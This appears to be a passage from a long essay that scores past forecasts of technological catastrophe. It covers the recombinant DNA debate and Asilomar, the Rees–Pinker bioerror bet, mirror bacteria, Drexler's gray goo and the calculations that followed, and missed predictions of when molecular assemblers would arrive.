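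The safeguards were physical and biological. Physical containment had four levels. The lowest required laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking, while the highest required air locks, showers and treatment of the air leaving the building. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The participants expected such strains to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

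Under this scheme, scientists could resume much of the work the 1974 letter had asked them to put off, including work with DNA from animal viruses. The conference still ruled out experiments with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, experiments with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. It dealt with accidents but not biological weapons.

Berg and colleagues also wrote that further research might show many of the hazards to be "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect". This committed them in advance to loosening the rules if the evidence allowed it, so it is hard to treat the later loosening as an embarrassment for them.

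In June 1976, the NIH issued rules, modeled on Asilomar, for the research it funded. The rules banned several types of experiment and set containment levels for the rest. Looser rules took effect in January 1979, and the NIH relaxed them several more times by 1982. By then, most routine work with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was exempt or needed only ordinary precautions. Members of Congress proposed laws to control the research, but none passed.

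### Chargaff, Cavalieri and Sinsheimer

The strongest warnings came after Asilomar, from scientists who thought the rules were too weak. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose measurements had helped reveal the structure of DNA, wrote to *Science* in June 1976 that "you cannot recall a new form of life". According to the Luxembourg magazine forum (2015), he also complained more broadly that science had mistreated the nucleus of the atom and then that of the cell, both times crossing a line that people should have feared to cross.

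Liebe Cavalieri, a biochemist at the Sloan-Kettering Institute in New York, came closest to forecasting extinction. In "New Strains of Life—or Death", an August 1976 article in the *New York Times Magazine*, he wrote that one unnoticed accident could "contaminate the entire earth with an ineradicable and dangerous agent". He added that the agent might stay hidden until its deadly effects were complete. But he did not say it would kill everyone, and he gave no date or probability.

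Time reported that Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, feared the unpredictable results of breaching what he called nature's "evolutionary barrier" between different kinds of creatures. If bacteria had never carried animal genes before, nobody could know what effect those genes would have. The microbiologist Bernard Davis replied that gut bacteria live among dying human cells and must have picked up human DNA countless times, with no disaster that anyone has noticed.

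All three men warned chiefly about irreversible spread, and none of them clearly forecast extinction. Chargaff was right that a released organism can be impossible to recall. Engineered canola now grows wild along roads in North Dakota, and nobody is likely to remove it all. But spread is harmful only if the organism itself is harmful, and the canola has not done the kind of damage that he and Cavalieri feared.

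The argument became bitter. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. Time reported that protesters at a 1977 National Academy of Sciences forum took over the stage, chanting "We shall not be cloned". James Watson, who co-discovered the double helix and had signed the 1974 letter, was by then calling the critics "kooks" and "incompetents".

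### Testing the feared hazard on mice

Meanwhile, a group at the NIH led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe tested whether bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus could infect animals, the fear that had stopped Berg. They chose polyoma, which infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in newborn rodents. Infected mice make antibodies to the virus, so a blood test would reveal even a mild infection.

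The researchers put the virus's complete DNA into a weakened strain of *E. coli*. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and later tested the animals' blood. For comparison, they gave other mice the virus itself or its purified DNA. They worked under the strictest containment, as the 1976 rules required.

They published the results in two papers in *Science* in March 1979. The live weakened bacteria infected none of the mice, whether swallowed or injected. When the researchers injected the recombinant DNA without the bacteria, some forms of it did infect mice, but far less efficiently than the virus. Putting the DNA into bacteria had therefore made a dangerous virus much safer to handle.

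Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Nature* later that year that the experiments had not assessed all the risks. They had a point, since the group had tested one virus in one species of bacterium, and some of the recombinant material had proved infectious. The experiments also did not test toxin genes, or Sinsheimer's fear that animal genes might make bacteria behave in unexpected ways. But Martin and Rowe had chosen the virus because it would make any hazard easy to detect, much as the physicists at Los Alamos had assumed the worst about burning nitrogen.

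Other findings also suggested that the risk was low. In 1975, British researchers reported that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived only briefly in volunteers who swallowed it. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in gut infections concluded that researchers were unlikely to turn this strain into an epidemic one by accident. An epidemic strain needs several abilities, including clinging to the gut, resisting the body's defences and spreading to new hosts, and one added gene was very unlikely to supply them all. That same year, biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium that picked up such a gene could rarely use it.

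In 2008 Berg wrote in *Nature* that countless recombinant DNA experiments had since been done without a reported incident. Nobody has an exact count, but suppose there had been a million. If each had carried a three-in-a-million chance of starting an epidemic, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%, so the average risk per experiment was probably lower than three in a million. This record is far better evidence than a single survival is against a forecast of extinction, but it applies only to the kinds of experiment that people actually did.

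### Rees, Pinker and a million casualties

By the early 2000s, the debate had moved from gut bacteria to deliberate attacks and to research on dangerous viruses. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century (Yetman, *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, 2026). He also made a narrower forecast with a deadline.

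Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period beginning no later than the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the effect of an attack. According to the Long Now Foundation (2020), which adjudicates wagers on its Long Bets website, the psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, with $400 going to the winner's charity. Casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, but not those whom the germ killed only indirectly.

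Rees's bet was a dated claim about an intermediate step toward extinction, which people should be able to check. A million people are about 0.013% of humanity, so it was not a forecast of extinction itself. Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster, and that governments could enforce rules against it no better than they enforce drug laws. He worried about lone individuals as well as terrorist groups.

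Pinker answered that people take pessimists for serious thinkers and optimists for naive ones, which inflates estimates of the odds of disaster. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a germ. He also argued that any specific type of extreme event that has never happened is unlikely. He counted only a handful of deaths from bioterror, and 66 from an anthrax leak at a Soviet weapons plant.

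Pinker's count omits the influenza pandemic of 1977, which by one common estimate killed about 700,000 people. The virus was nearly identical to strains from around 1950, as if it had been kept frozen since then, and many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a failed vaccine trial. If they are right, a bioerror of roughly the size Rees had in mind had already happened. The pandemic came at the height of the dispute over recombinant DNA but had nothing to do with genetic engineering.

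### A winner without an answer

In a December 2024 article for the *Spectator*, the science writer Matt Ridley counts half a million confirmed COVID-19 deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. The second figure alone exceeds Rees's threshold. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome depended on the cause of the pandemic, which remained in doubt.

Pinker was right if the virus passed from an animal to people outside a laboratory, and Rees was right if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began. Rees would be right even if nobody had altered the virus, so an escape would not by itself confirm the older fear of genetic engineering.

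When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin for Covid-19, which would have made Pinker the winner. But in their joint article *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), both men said the evidence was too weak to settle the bet. They postponed the decision and warned that it might never come.

According to Ridley, Rees and Pinker agreed on a new rule in 2022. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven listed public health agencies had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) says in *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, that they took this criterion and deadline from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. That question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as "No", so Pinker won under the new rule.

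Neither of them thinks this answers the scientific question. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker put its probability at 0.6, so he won the bet even though he thought it somewhat more likely than not that Rees's prediction had come true.

The rule was a poor test of the truth, because most of the agencies had no reason to announce a view. Ridley, who favours the laboratory explanation, points out that the list included China's own agency and an English one that no longer existed. Suppose someone thinks a laboratory origin is 60% likely, and that there was a 2% chance that two agencies would endorse it if it were true and no chance if it were false. If no such endorsement comes, that person should lower the estimate only to 59.5%.

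Later assessments have not settled the origin of COVID-19. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence, and Fortune (2025) reported that it still considered both explanations plausible. Its statement did not affect the bet, because the CIA is not a public health agency and the deadline had passed. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization reported that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. Twenty-three of the group's original members add in *COVID's origins*, reprinted from *Nature* by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, that there can be no certainty without more data.

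A forecast can still get a provisional score when the outcome is uncertain. Taken at face value, an even-money bet implies that Rees gave his prediction at least a 50% chance. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens (lower is better). A hypothetical sceptic who said 5% would get 0.0025 if the virus came from an animal and 0.90 if it came from a laboratory. On average, the sceptic does better only if the chance that it came from a Wuhan laboratory is below about 28%. People on opposite sides of that figure will disagree about who forecast better, and the $400 bet gives them no reason to change their views.

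A million casualties is also far from extinction. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic directly or indirectly caused about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. That was about 0.2% of the world's population.

### Exaggerated fears, or precautions that worked

Some people think this was a false alarm, in which scientists frightened themselves and the public about bacteria that could barely survive outside a flask, and regulations then delayed useful research for several years. Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. The record since then is reassuring. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria. Rees and Pinker note that more than 300 million Americans had eaten genetically modified crops for two decades without harm.

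Others credit the precautions with preventing an epidemic. Nobody can directly observe the accidents that weakened bacteria and careful procedures prevented. But if the 1976 rules had been preventing an epidemic, one should have followed when the NIH relaxed them and the number of experiments grew enormously. None did, so the fears were exaggerated for ordinary work with *E. coli*.

The same check doesn't work for the most dangerous experiments, because controls on them were never lifted. Work with toxin genes and highly infectious microbes still requires special approval or containment. The lack of disasters from these experiments may be due to low danger, good precautions or a small number of attempts, and the record isn't enough to tell which.

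Some of that research has also become more worrying. In 2011, groups in the Netherlands and the United States altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government stopped funding such experiments in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017. In 2018, a Canadian team reported that it had made horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Rees and Pinker doubt that an agreement like Asilomar could control such work today, because research is now more global and commercial, and no authority can enforce rules everywhere. Respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey considered engineered pandemics a much greater extinction risk than natural ones.

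This later danger only partly supports the critics of the 1970s. Cavalieri was right that a biological accident could reach the whole world, but he expected it to come from routine gene-splicing. The current concern is about research on viruses that are already dangerous, and about people who might release one on purpose.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about the danger of mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Katarzyna Adamala and colleagues argued in "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", published in *Science*, that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that few natural predators could keep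 it in check.

Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans. This goes beyond anything in the 1974 letter, but it is as hard to score as the statement about nuclear winter by Paul Ehrlich and colleagues. They were a little more definite about timing, and thought that building a mirror bacterium would take at least ten years and large investments.

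They recommended that nobody make a mirror cell unless compelling evidence emerges that it would be safe, and that funders not support work towards one. Berg's committee had asked laboratories to wait some months before starting experiments they were ready to run, whereas this group asked scientists to give up a project that was still distant. Some of its members had a stake in the matter. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped, much as Berg had given up the tumour-virus experiment.

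## Gray goo: Drexler's 1986 warning and the calculations that followed

A mirror bacterium would be dangerous mainly because it could copy itself. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler warned of the same danger from machines. In *Engines of Creation*, he predicted that people would be able to build things by putting each molecule in a chosen place, and he called this nanotechnology. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote the foreword and judged the thinking "technically sound". Much of the book is about benefits, such as repairing diseased cells and building better spacecraft. The warning about gray goo, a mass of self-copying machines that escape and consume the living world, is in chapter 11.

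### The assembler

Drexler wrote that people have always shaped matter in bulk, and that even a chip manufacturer moves atoms around by the trillion. Cells work more finely, using ribosomes, molecular machines that link small molecules into a protein in the order specified by a strand of RNA. Drexler took this as proof that machines of that size could be programmed. He expected biochemists to build new machines out of protein, then use those to build sturdier ones.

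The goal was to build an assembler, a machine with tiny arms that would bond molecules wherever its program directed. It could make almost any stable object, including another assembler. Chemists later disputed whether such a machine could work, but Drexler's warning and the later calculations are all based on the assumption that it could.

Drexler feared accidents with assemblers that could survive in the open. Artificial plants with leaves no better than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants with inedible foliage. Tough artificial bacteria that ate anything could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The machines need not be gray or gooey. The name "gray goo" was meant to make them sound unimpressive, since something that displaced all life might still be less interesting than crabgrass.

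Drexler also feared that a government could deliberately use assemblers to multiply its weapons very quickly, or release self-copying machines that would act like programmable germs. He wrote that devastating the Earth with nuclear bombs would take rare materials and a great deal of hardware, but a single self-copying speck made of ordinary elements might be enough to destroy all life.

Drexler named extinction as a possible result but gave it no probability, so the warning cannot be given a Brier score. He also made it conditional, writing that dangerous replicators could be impossible to stop "at least if we make no preparation". Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, recalled that he had sketched a worst case because he feared the public would be too taken with the benefits to think about the risks.

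### The copying arithmetic

Drexler illustrated self-replication with a single assembler in a bottle of chemicals. The assembler has a billion atoms and places a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes to divide. Each copy then copies itself too, so the number of assemblers doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there are 2³⁶ assemblers, about 69 billion. The nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle reprint the example in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004).

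If the machines are made of carbon, all 69 billion together weigh only about 1.4 milligrams. Their combined mass passes a tonne after 18 hours, the mass of all living things after 30 and the mass of the Earth after 38.

The fastest-growing bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes. If a single bacterium kept this up, its descendants would outweigh the Earth within two days, but bacteria run out of food first. Drexler made the same point about his own example, noting that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before then.

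The result assumes unlimited material and energy for every machine at once. According to Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, machines that covered all the Earth's land and ran on sunlight could build at most about 60,000 tonnes of new machinery a second. Once they reached that limit, their total mass would grow at a constant rate instead of continuing to double. Matching the mass of the Earth would then take about three billion years, not 38 hours.

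The machines would, however, need only 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things. Life weighs about a billionth as much as the planet and, unlike rock, is full of fuel. The arithmetic gives no support to the forecast that machines will consume the Earth, but it leaves open whether they could consume everything alive on it.

### Freitas and the heat limit

Freitas worked at Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to build assemblers. Fourteen years after Drexler's book, he wrote that nobody had systematically assessed the risk. Butler (2001), in *Gray Goo discussion*, called Freitas's paper the first publication on gray goo that might qualify as research. Freitas used the term "ecophagy", the eating of an ecosystem, and looked for whatever would slow it down.

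Freitas first considered what the machines would consume. Living things would supply both building material and fuel, because carbon makes up about 23% of living matter by weight but only 0.03% of the Earth's crust, and ordinary rock contains almost no usable energy. He estimated the total mass of living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, which would provide enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines.

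He next estimated the fastest possible growth. A machine able to digest every kind of living matter would need at least 70 million atoms and would take perhaps 100 seconds to copy itself. If every new part goes to work at once, the mass of machines after a time t is

M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ),

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine and τ is the copying time. Growing from one machine to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg takes about 76 copying times, or 7,600 seconds. Freitas rounds this to 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours, as the theoretical minimum. A shortage of sulphur, which the designs of the time required, might lengthen the copying time by a factor of up to 41 and stretch two hours to more than three days.

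The machines would also have to travel. If they drifted on the wind at 10 metres a second, they would take about a month to cover the planet from a single laboratory. Releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut this to six hours, and a million sites would cut it to 40 minutes. Only a planned attack could come close to the three-hour minimum, since an accident would normally start in one place.

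The most important limit was heat. Freitas adopted Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 megajoules (MJ), five times what a kilogram of wood gives off when it burns. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets hotter. Each temperature therefore allows only a certain rate of construction. The last doubling matters most, because it has to build as much as all the earlier doublings together. Its shortest possible duration is

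t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S).

E is the heat from the last doubling, about 5 × 10²³ joules. The first term in the brackets is the heat that Earth, with radius R, radiates at temperature T (ε and σ are constants), and S is the heat it receives from the Sun. At 4°C above Freitas's baseline, the expression in brackets is about 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 500 times humanity's present energy use. Dividing E by this gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 19 months.

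Freitas repeated the calculation for other temperatures and for more efficient machines.

| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C of warming) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas considered 4°C of warming close to the point where climate scientists would notice at once. This gives the paper's best-known result, that a swarm trying to stay below that point would need about 20 months, but the figure covers only the last doubling. By his own rule, the whole phase in which heat limits growth lasts about twice as long, so the slow scenario should take more than three years. In a faster scenario, with the Earth at 27°C, heat begins to limit growth when the machines weigh 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of living matter, and the last 17 doublings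 take seven months.

So at 100 MJ per kilogram, the machines could not both spread fast and stay hidden. Freitas concluded that in every scenario he examined, careful monitoring would reveal the machines early enough for a defence. He recommended infrared surveillance by satellite, research on countermeasures and an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves. He also thought such machines "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because designing one would take a long and deliberate effort.

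Freitas also considered machines that float in the air and could build themselves from carbon dioxide and sunlight until they blocked out the Sun. He calculated that, ignoring the time they need to spread, they would go from blocking 1% of sunlight, which instruments of the time could detect, to blocking all of it in about three and a half hours. As a defence, he proposed a fleet of tiny machines carrying nets, launched from a million sites, which would take 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once. He expected better dust monitors to give much earlier warning, and noted that the swarm would grow more slowly once it had blocked the light. Even so, the defence would have to be in place before anyone knew of an attack.

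### Finney and McCluskey object

The programmer Hal Finney welcomed the calculations but disagreed that they were reassuring. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to an online discussion list, Finney (2000) pointed out that the 20-month scenario makes sense only if the goal is to consume the whole living world unnoticed. People would notice the destruction of a city like New York long before they measured a rise in temperature, so an attacker would at some point accept detection and go faster.

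Finney also criticized the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram. By Freitas's own estimate, plants use only 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, so Freitas was assuming that advanced machines would be less efficient than plants. At 10 MJ, the seven-month scenario shrinks to about three weeks. Drexler thought that 0.1 MJ was possible in theory. Freitas had answered part of this in the paper, arguing that early machines would probably waste energy and that enzymes had become efficient over aeons of evolution.

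Finney also complained that Freitas treated detection as the hard part. Freitas's paper describes a defence in which 10²¹ microscopic machines inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Building that would take far more advanced technology than Freitas's imagined attackers had, and Finney thought gray goo could destroy the world many times over before such a defence was ready.

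The next day Finney described a worse attack, in which someone scatters billions of dormant machines around the world as dust and they all begin copying at once. There need not be a visible hot spot. By the time the planet has warmed noticeably, six or seven more doublings would produce enough heat to hold it at the boiling point of water. At 100 seconds per doubling, that would take about eleven minutes.

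Finney wrote as though the Earth would also boil in minutes, which is too fast. He calculated how soon the machines could reach the necessary power, about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ watts, but heating takes time. Freitas's figure for the heat capacity of living matter implies that this much power would warm it by roughly one degree a minute, even if no heat escaped. Forests would take about an hour and a half to reach boiling point and the air would take much longer, though the extra time would hardly help a defender who had made no preparations.

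Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper, defended it. He wrote that existing sensors could detect very small hot spots and that infrared space telescopes could be pointed at the Earth (Bradbury 2000). Eugene Leitl (2000) answered that the machines might first spread out of sight, and thought that only sensors distributed across the whole landscape would be enough. Bradbury then explained that he had meant the satellites mainly for detecting accidents, which usually start at one point and would show up in time. He regarded Finney's dust as a weapon that required advanced technology. Finney asked which part was advanced: making trillions of particles, coating them with rock or dropping them from aeroplanes.

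On another mailing list, Peter McCluskey (2000) questioned whether heat would limit the machines as much as Freitas thought. He suggested that they could carry heat away from the advancing edge into areas they had already stripped. They also would not need to turn everything they killed into copies. A machine might convert a tenth of the nearby living matter and store the rest in a "stomach", which would let the destruction spread about ten times faster than Freitas's limit allowed. McCluskey argued that the right figure to use was the least energy needed to kill a kilogram of life, which nobody had calculated. He added that early detection had not stopped AIDS, wildfires or invasions.

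Freitas's case is fairly good for an accident, in which the machines start from one place, make no attempt to hide and need weeks to cross the world, but it is weak for an attack. The physicists who studied whether the atmosphere could burn had assumed the worst wherever they were unsure, but Freitas based his main conclusion on the least efficient machines in his table, which heat slows most. Heat would have given almost no protection against the most efficient ones.

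### Factories instead of microbes

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that the small free-living assembler, the machine people had feared, was a poor way to make things.

A manufacturer that wants to expand production quickly can use a factory that builds the parts of a second factory. No single machine inside needs to be able to copy itself. Each can be fixed in place and do one job, with purified chemicals, power and instructions supplied from outside. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, compares a machine removed from such a factory to a light bulb out of its socket. Drexler described such a factory as a bulky box with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a desktop printer.

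A runaway replicator would also have to move about, digest whatever it found, collect energy and carry a full set of instructions for building itself. Each ability is hard to engineer, and none is useful to a factory owner. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that nobody would make such a machine by mistake, and that governments could prohibit anything like it without giving up the benefits of the technology.

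The Institute of Physics press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) acknowledges that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators. Phoenix and Drexler thought that someone could build one on purpose, but with great difficulty and little to gain. They considered military competition a larger danger, because weapons that did not copy themselves would be easier to make and would attract more money.

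Many readers missed the distinction. Drexler complained that an Australian newspaper reported him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and then, two sentences later, as warning of a far more serious danger.

The argument about incentives is convincing for manufacturers but weaker for people who want to cause destruction. Jacobstein concedes that a determined and sophisticated group of terrorists might engineer a replicator able to spread in the wild. The argument also came from people with an interest in calming the public. Finney had already suspected that the Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, was playing down gray goo for political reasons. However, Drexler wrote that researchers had begun to drop small self-copying machines from their designs more than a decade earlier, well before the alarm of 2000, and the engineering reasons for doing so are valid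 regardless of who gives them.

### The Foresight guidelines

The institute had meanwhile been writing rules for a technology that did not yet exist. Drexler, Merkle and ten others drafted them at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. They were still debating whether the text was ready to publish when Bill Joy, a computer scientist, warned about self-copying technologies in *Wired* in April 2000. The institute released the first public version that June (*Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology*, 2000).

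The Foresight Institute's central rule was that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The institute suggested several ways for designers to ensure this.

- A replicator could depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, so that it would starve outside the laboratory.
- It could receive its building instructions by broadcast and carry none of its own, so that switching off the transmitter would stop the copying.
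- If it did carry instructions, designers should encrypt them in such a way that any copying error would scramble the whole blueprint. A machine with a small mutation would then fail to reproduce, and evolution could not begin.
- Replicating systems should keep audit trails, and designers could build in a date on which a device would stop working.

The drafters took the American rules on recombinant DNA as their model and hoped for similar self-regulation. Joy joined a discussion of the text in May 2000 and suggested lower insurance premiums as an incentive for developers to follow the guidelines. The group did not endorse a treaty, reasoning that a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it.

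By 2006 Jacobstein had rewritten the guidelines as scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. He adopted the argument for factories, writing that manufacturing needed no autonomous replicators, and treated deliberate abuse as the risk that good design could not remove. He also warned that the factories could mass-produce cheap and very strong conventional weapons.

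Unlike Berg's moratorium, the guidelines did not stop any work, because no laboratory was ready to build a replicator in 2000. So the absence of gray goo since then is not evidence that they worked. The guidelines would matter only if someone came close to building an assembler and chose to follow them.

### A warning revised before it could be tested

In 1986 Drexler warned that a simple laboratory accident could end life on Earth. By 2004 he was calling the gray goo scenario an "obsolete distraction" and saying that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with the technology. His views on whether and when the machines would arrive changed much less.

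Tests on mice had helped calm biologists about recombinant DNA, but nobody could test self-replicating machines that did not exist. Freitas's heat limit depends on an efficiency that nobody has measured, and the argument that engineers will build factories instead of self-replicating machines depends on what they will find convenient. Both arguments suggest that an accident is unlikely, but they are much weaker than the evidence that a nuclear bomb cannot ignite the atmosphere.

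Drexler described what self-copying machines might do if people built them without preparation. Nobody has built them, so gray goo should not be counted as a failed prophecy. The public remembers the original idea far better than the revision. Drexler partly blamed the alliteration, and wrote that the idea would have attracted less attention if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

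## When the molecular assembler was expected, and why it has not been built

Drexler and others also forecast when assemblers would arrive, and most of those dates have passed. In 1995 *Wired* magazine printed a table in which five experts each gave a year for the first molecular assembler.

| Expert | Field | Year given for an assembler | Years late by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Birge | Chemistry | 2005 | 21 |
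| Donald Brenner | Materials science | 2025 | 1 |
| Eric Drexler | Engineering | 2015 | 11 |
| J. Storrs Hall | Computer science | 2010 | 16 |
| Richard Smalley | Chemistry | 2000 | 26 |
| Average | | 2011 | 15 |

The experts also predicted dates for a nanocomputer, the repair of living cells, the first commercial product and the first law on nanotechnology. The predictions about products and laws are hard to score, because companies have sold many things as nanotechnology that have nothing to do with assemblers.

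The experts each named a single year without giving a probability. If each meant the year by which an assembler was as likely as not to exist, each had an even chance of naming a year that was too early. Five independent experts would all do so only once in 32 times. These five were not independent, since they knew the same books and laboratory results, so the table is better evidence of shared optimism than of five separate mistakes.

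### What Smalley may have meant

Smalley's date is the strangest, because he became the best-known critic of the idea. In 2001 he wrote an article for Scientific American, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, on how soon people would see the robots Drexler imagined, and its opening lines include the answer: "The simple answer is never."

Smalley may have had a weaker machine than an assembler in mind in 1995, such as a tool that makes and breaks chosen chemical bonds. On that reading his forecast of 2000 was correct. That year Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues took a simple organic reaction through all its steps with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a very sharp needle just above a surface. He would not have meant a tool that only moves single atoms, because one already existed. In 1990 Don Eigler's group at IBM reported using the same kind of microscope to spell out the company's name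 with 35 xenon atoms.

Smalley knew what Drexler meant by an assembler. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces a 2003 exchange of letters in which Smalley told Drexler that he had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and that it had led him to start working in nanotechnology. So he may have changed his mind. By 2001 he also had a reason to speak more strongly, because he thought talk of dangerous robots threatened public support for the field. The year in the table fits either explanation. If he meant Drexler's machine, his forecast was the worst of the five. Leaving it out moves the average only from 2011 to 2014.

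### Other dates

The roboticist Hans Moravec, reviewing *Engines of Creation*, reported that Drexler expected the technology in under fifty years. Drexler made a bolder forecast about computers in *Wired* in 1993, now kept in Elon University's database of old predictions. He expected devices to shrink to the size of molecules around 2015, so that a million 1993 supercomputers could fit in a pocket. The fastest computer of 2015 filled a large hall and was still less powerful than a million of the fastest computers of mid-1993.

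The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, founded by Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, made the most explicit forecast of molecular manufacturing, the making of large products with molecular machines. Treder thought it might arrive by 2010, "likely will by 2015, and almost certainly will by 2020" (Treder 2005, in *A Time to Prepare*). That same year, the Center wrote on the website of IEET, a futurist think tank, that it was expert in nanotechnology, though not in machine intelligence, and felt "safe in stating" that molecular manufacturing was likely within ten years. Phoenix had allowed more time in 2003, when he had "very little doubt" that it would come within three decades, though he said it might take only ten years (Kurzweil Library, *Molecular Manufacturing*, 2003).

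Five years after the Center's founding, *CRN at Five Years Old* (Treder, 2008) postponed the forecast dates by about five years, so the machines were still expected to be about as far off as before. Treder also reported that mainstream scientists had changed their estimates from "never" to perhaps around 2030, which he took as a sign that the two sides were converging.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected molecular assembly to provide tools against poverty, pollution and disease "by the 2020s" (Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*). The physicist Richard Jones recalls on his blog Soft Machines (*The slow road to digital matter*) that in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025, a few years before superhuman AI.

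| Forecaster | Forecast | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | The technology in under fifty years | Open until 2036 |
| Drexler, 1993 | Molecule-sized computer devices around 2015 | Failed, but not a forecast of an assembler |
| Smalley, 2001 | Never | Right so far, though no date could confirm it |
| Phoenix, 2003 | Within thirty years, perhaps ten | Open until 2033 |
| Kurzweil, 2003 | Tools against poverty and disease by the 2020s | Too vague to score |
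| The Center, 2005 | Likely by 2015, almost certainly by 2020 | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 | Failed, unless "around" allows several more years |
| The Center, 2008 | Almost certainly by 2020 to 2025 | Failed |

If "likely" means 70% and "almost certainly" means 95%, the Center's two claims from 2005 get poor Brier scores of 0.49 and 0.90. Only the forecasts that allowed thirty years or more remain open.

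### The argument about fingers

Smalley objected to the assembler on chemical grounds. He argued in 2001 that to control a reaction, a machine would have to control every atom near the place where the new bond forms, perhaps ten of them, with a separate finger for each. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into so small a space and too sticky to release what they were holding.

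Others had made a similar complaint before. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) mocked a "Cult of Nanotechnology" whose members imagined handling atoms like the parts of a model.

Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would bring a reactive molecule to the right spot, and the molecule's own bonds would keep its other atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without fingers, in every living cell.

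Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes need water. A machine that depended on them could not build anything unstable in water, and living things have never made a silicon crystal or steel. If the machine worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries", and Smalley asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes and that conveyors and mechanical arms would bring the molecules together. Since molecules would meet only where the machine put them, most unwanted reactions could never start. He called this machine-phase chemistry. Its basic operation, making bonds by mechanically positioning reactive molecules, is called mechanosynthesis.

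In the last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He argued that the atoms have to follow a particular path as the bonds change, and that an arm that moves in only a few directions cannot steer them all along it. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably this way.

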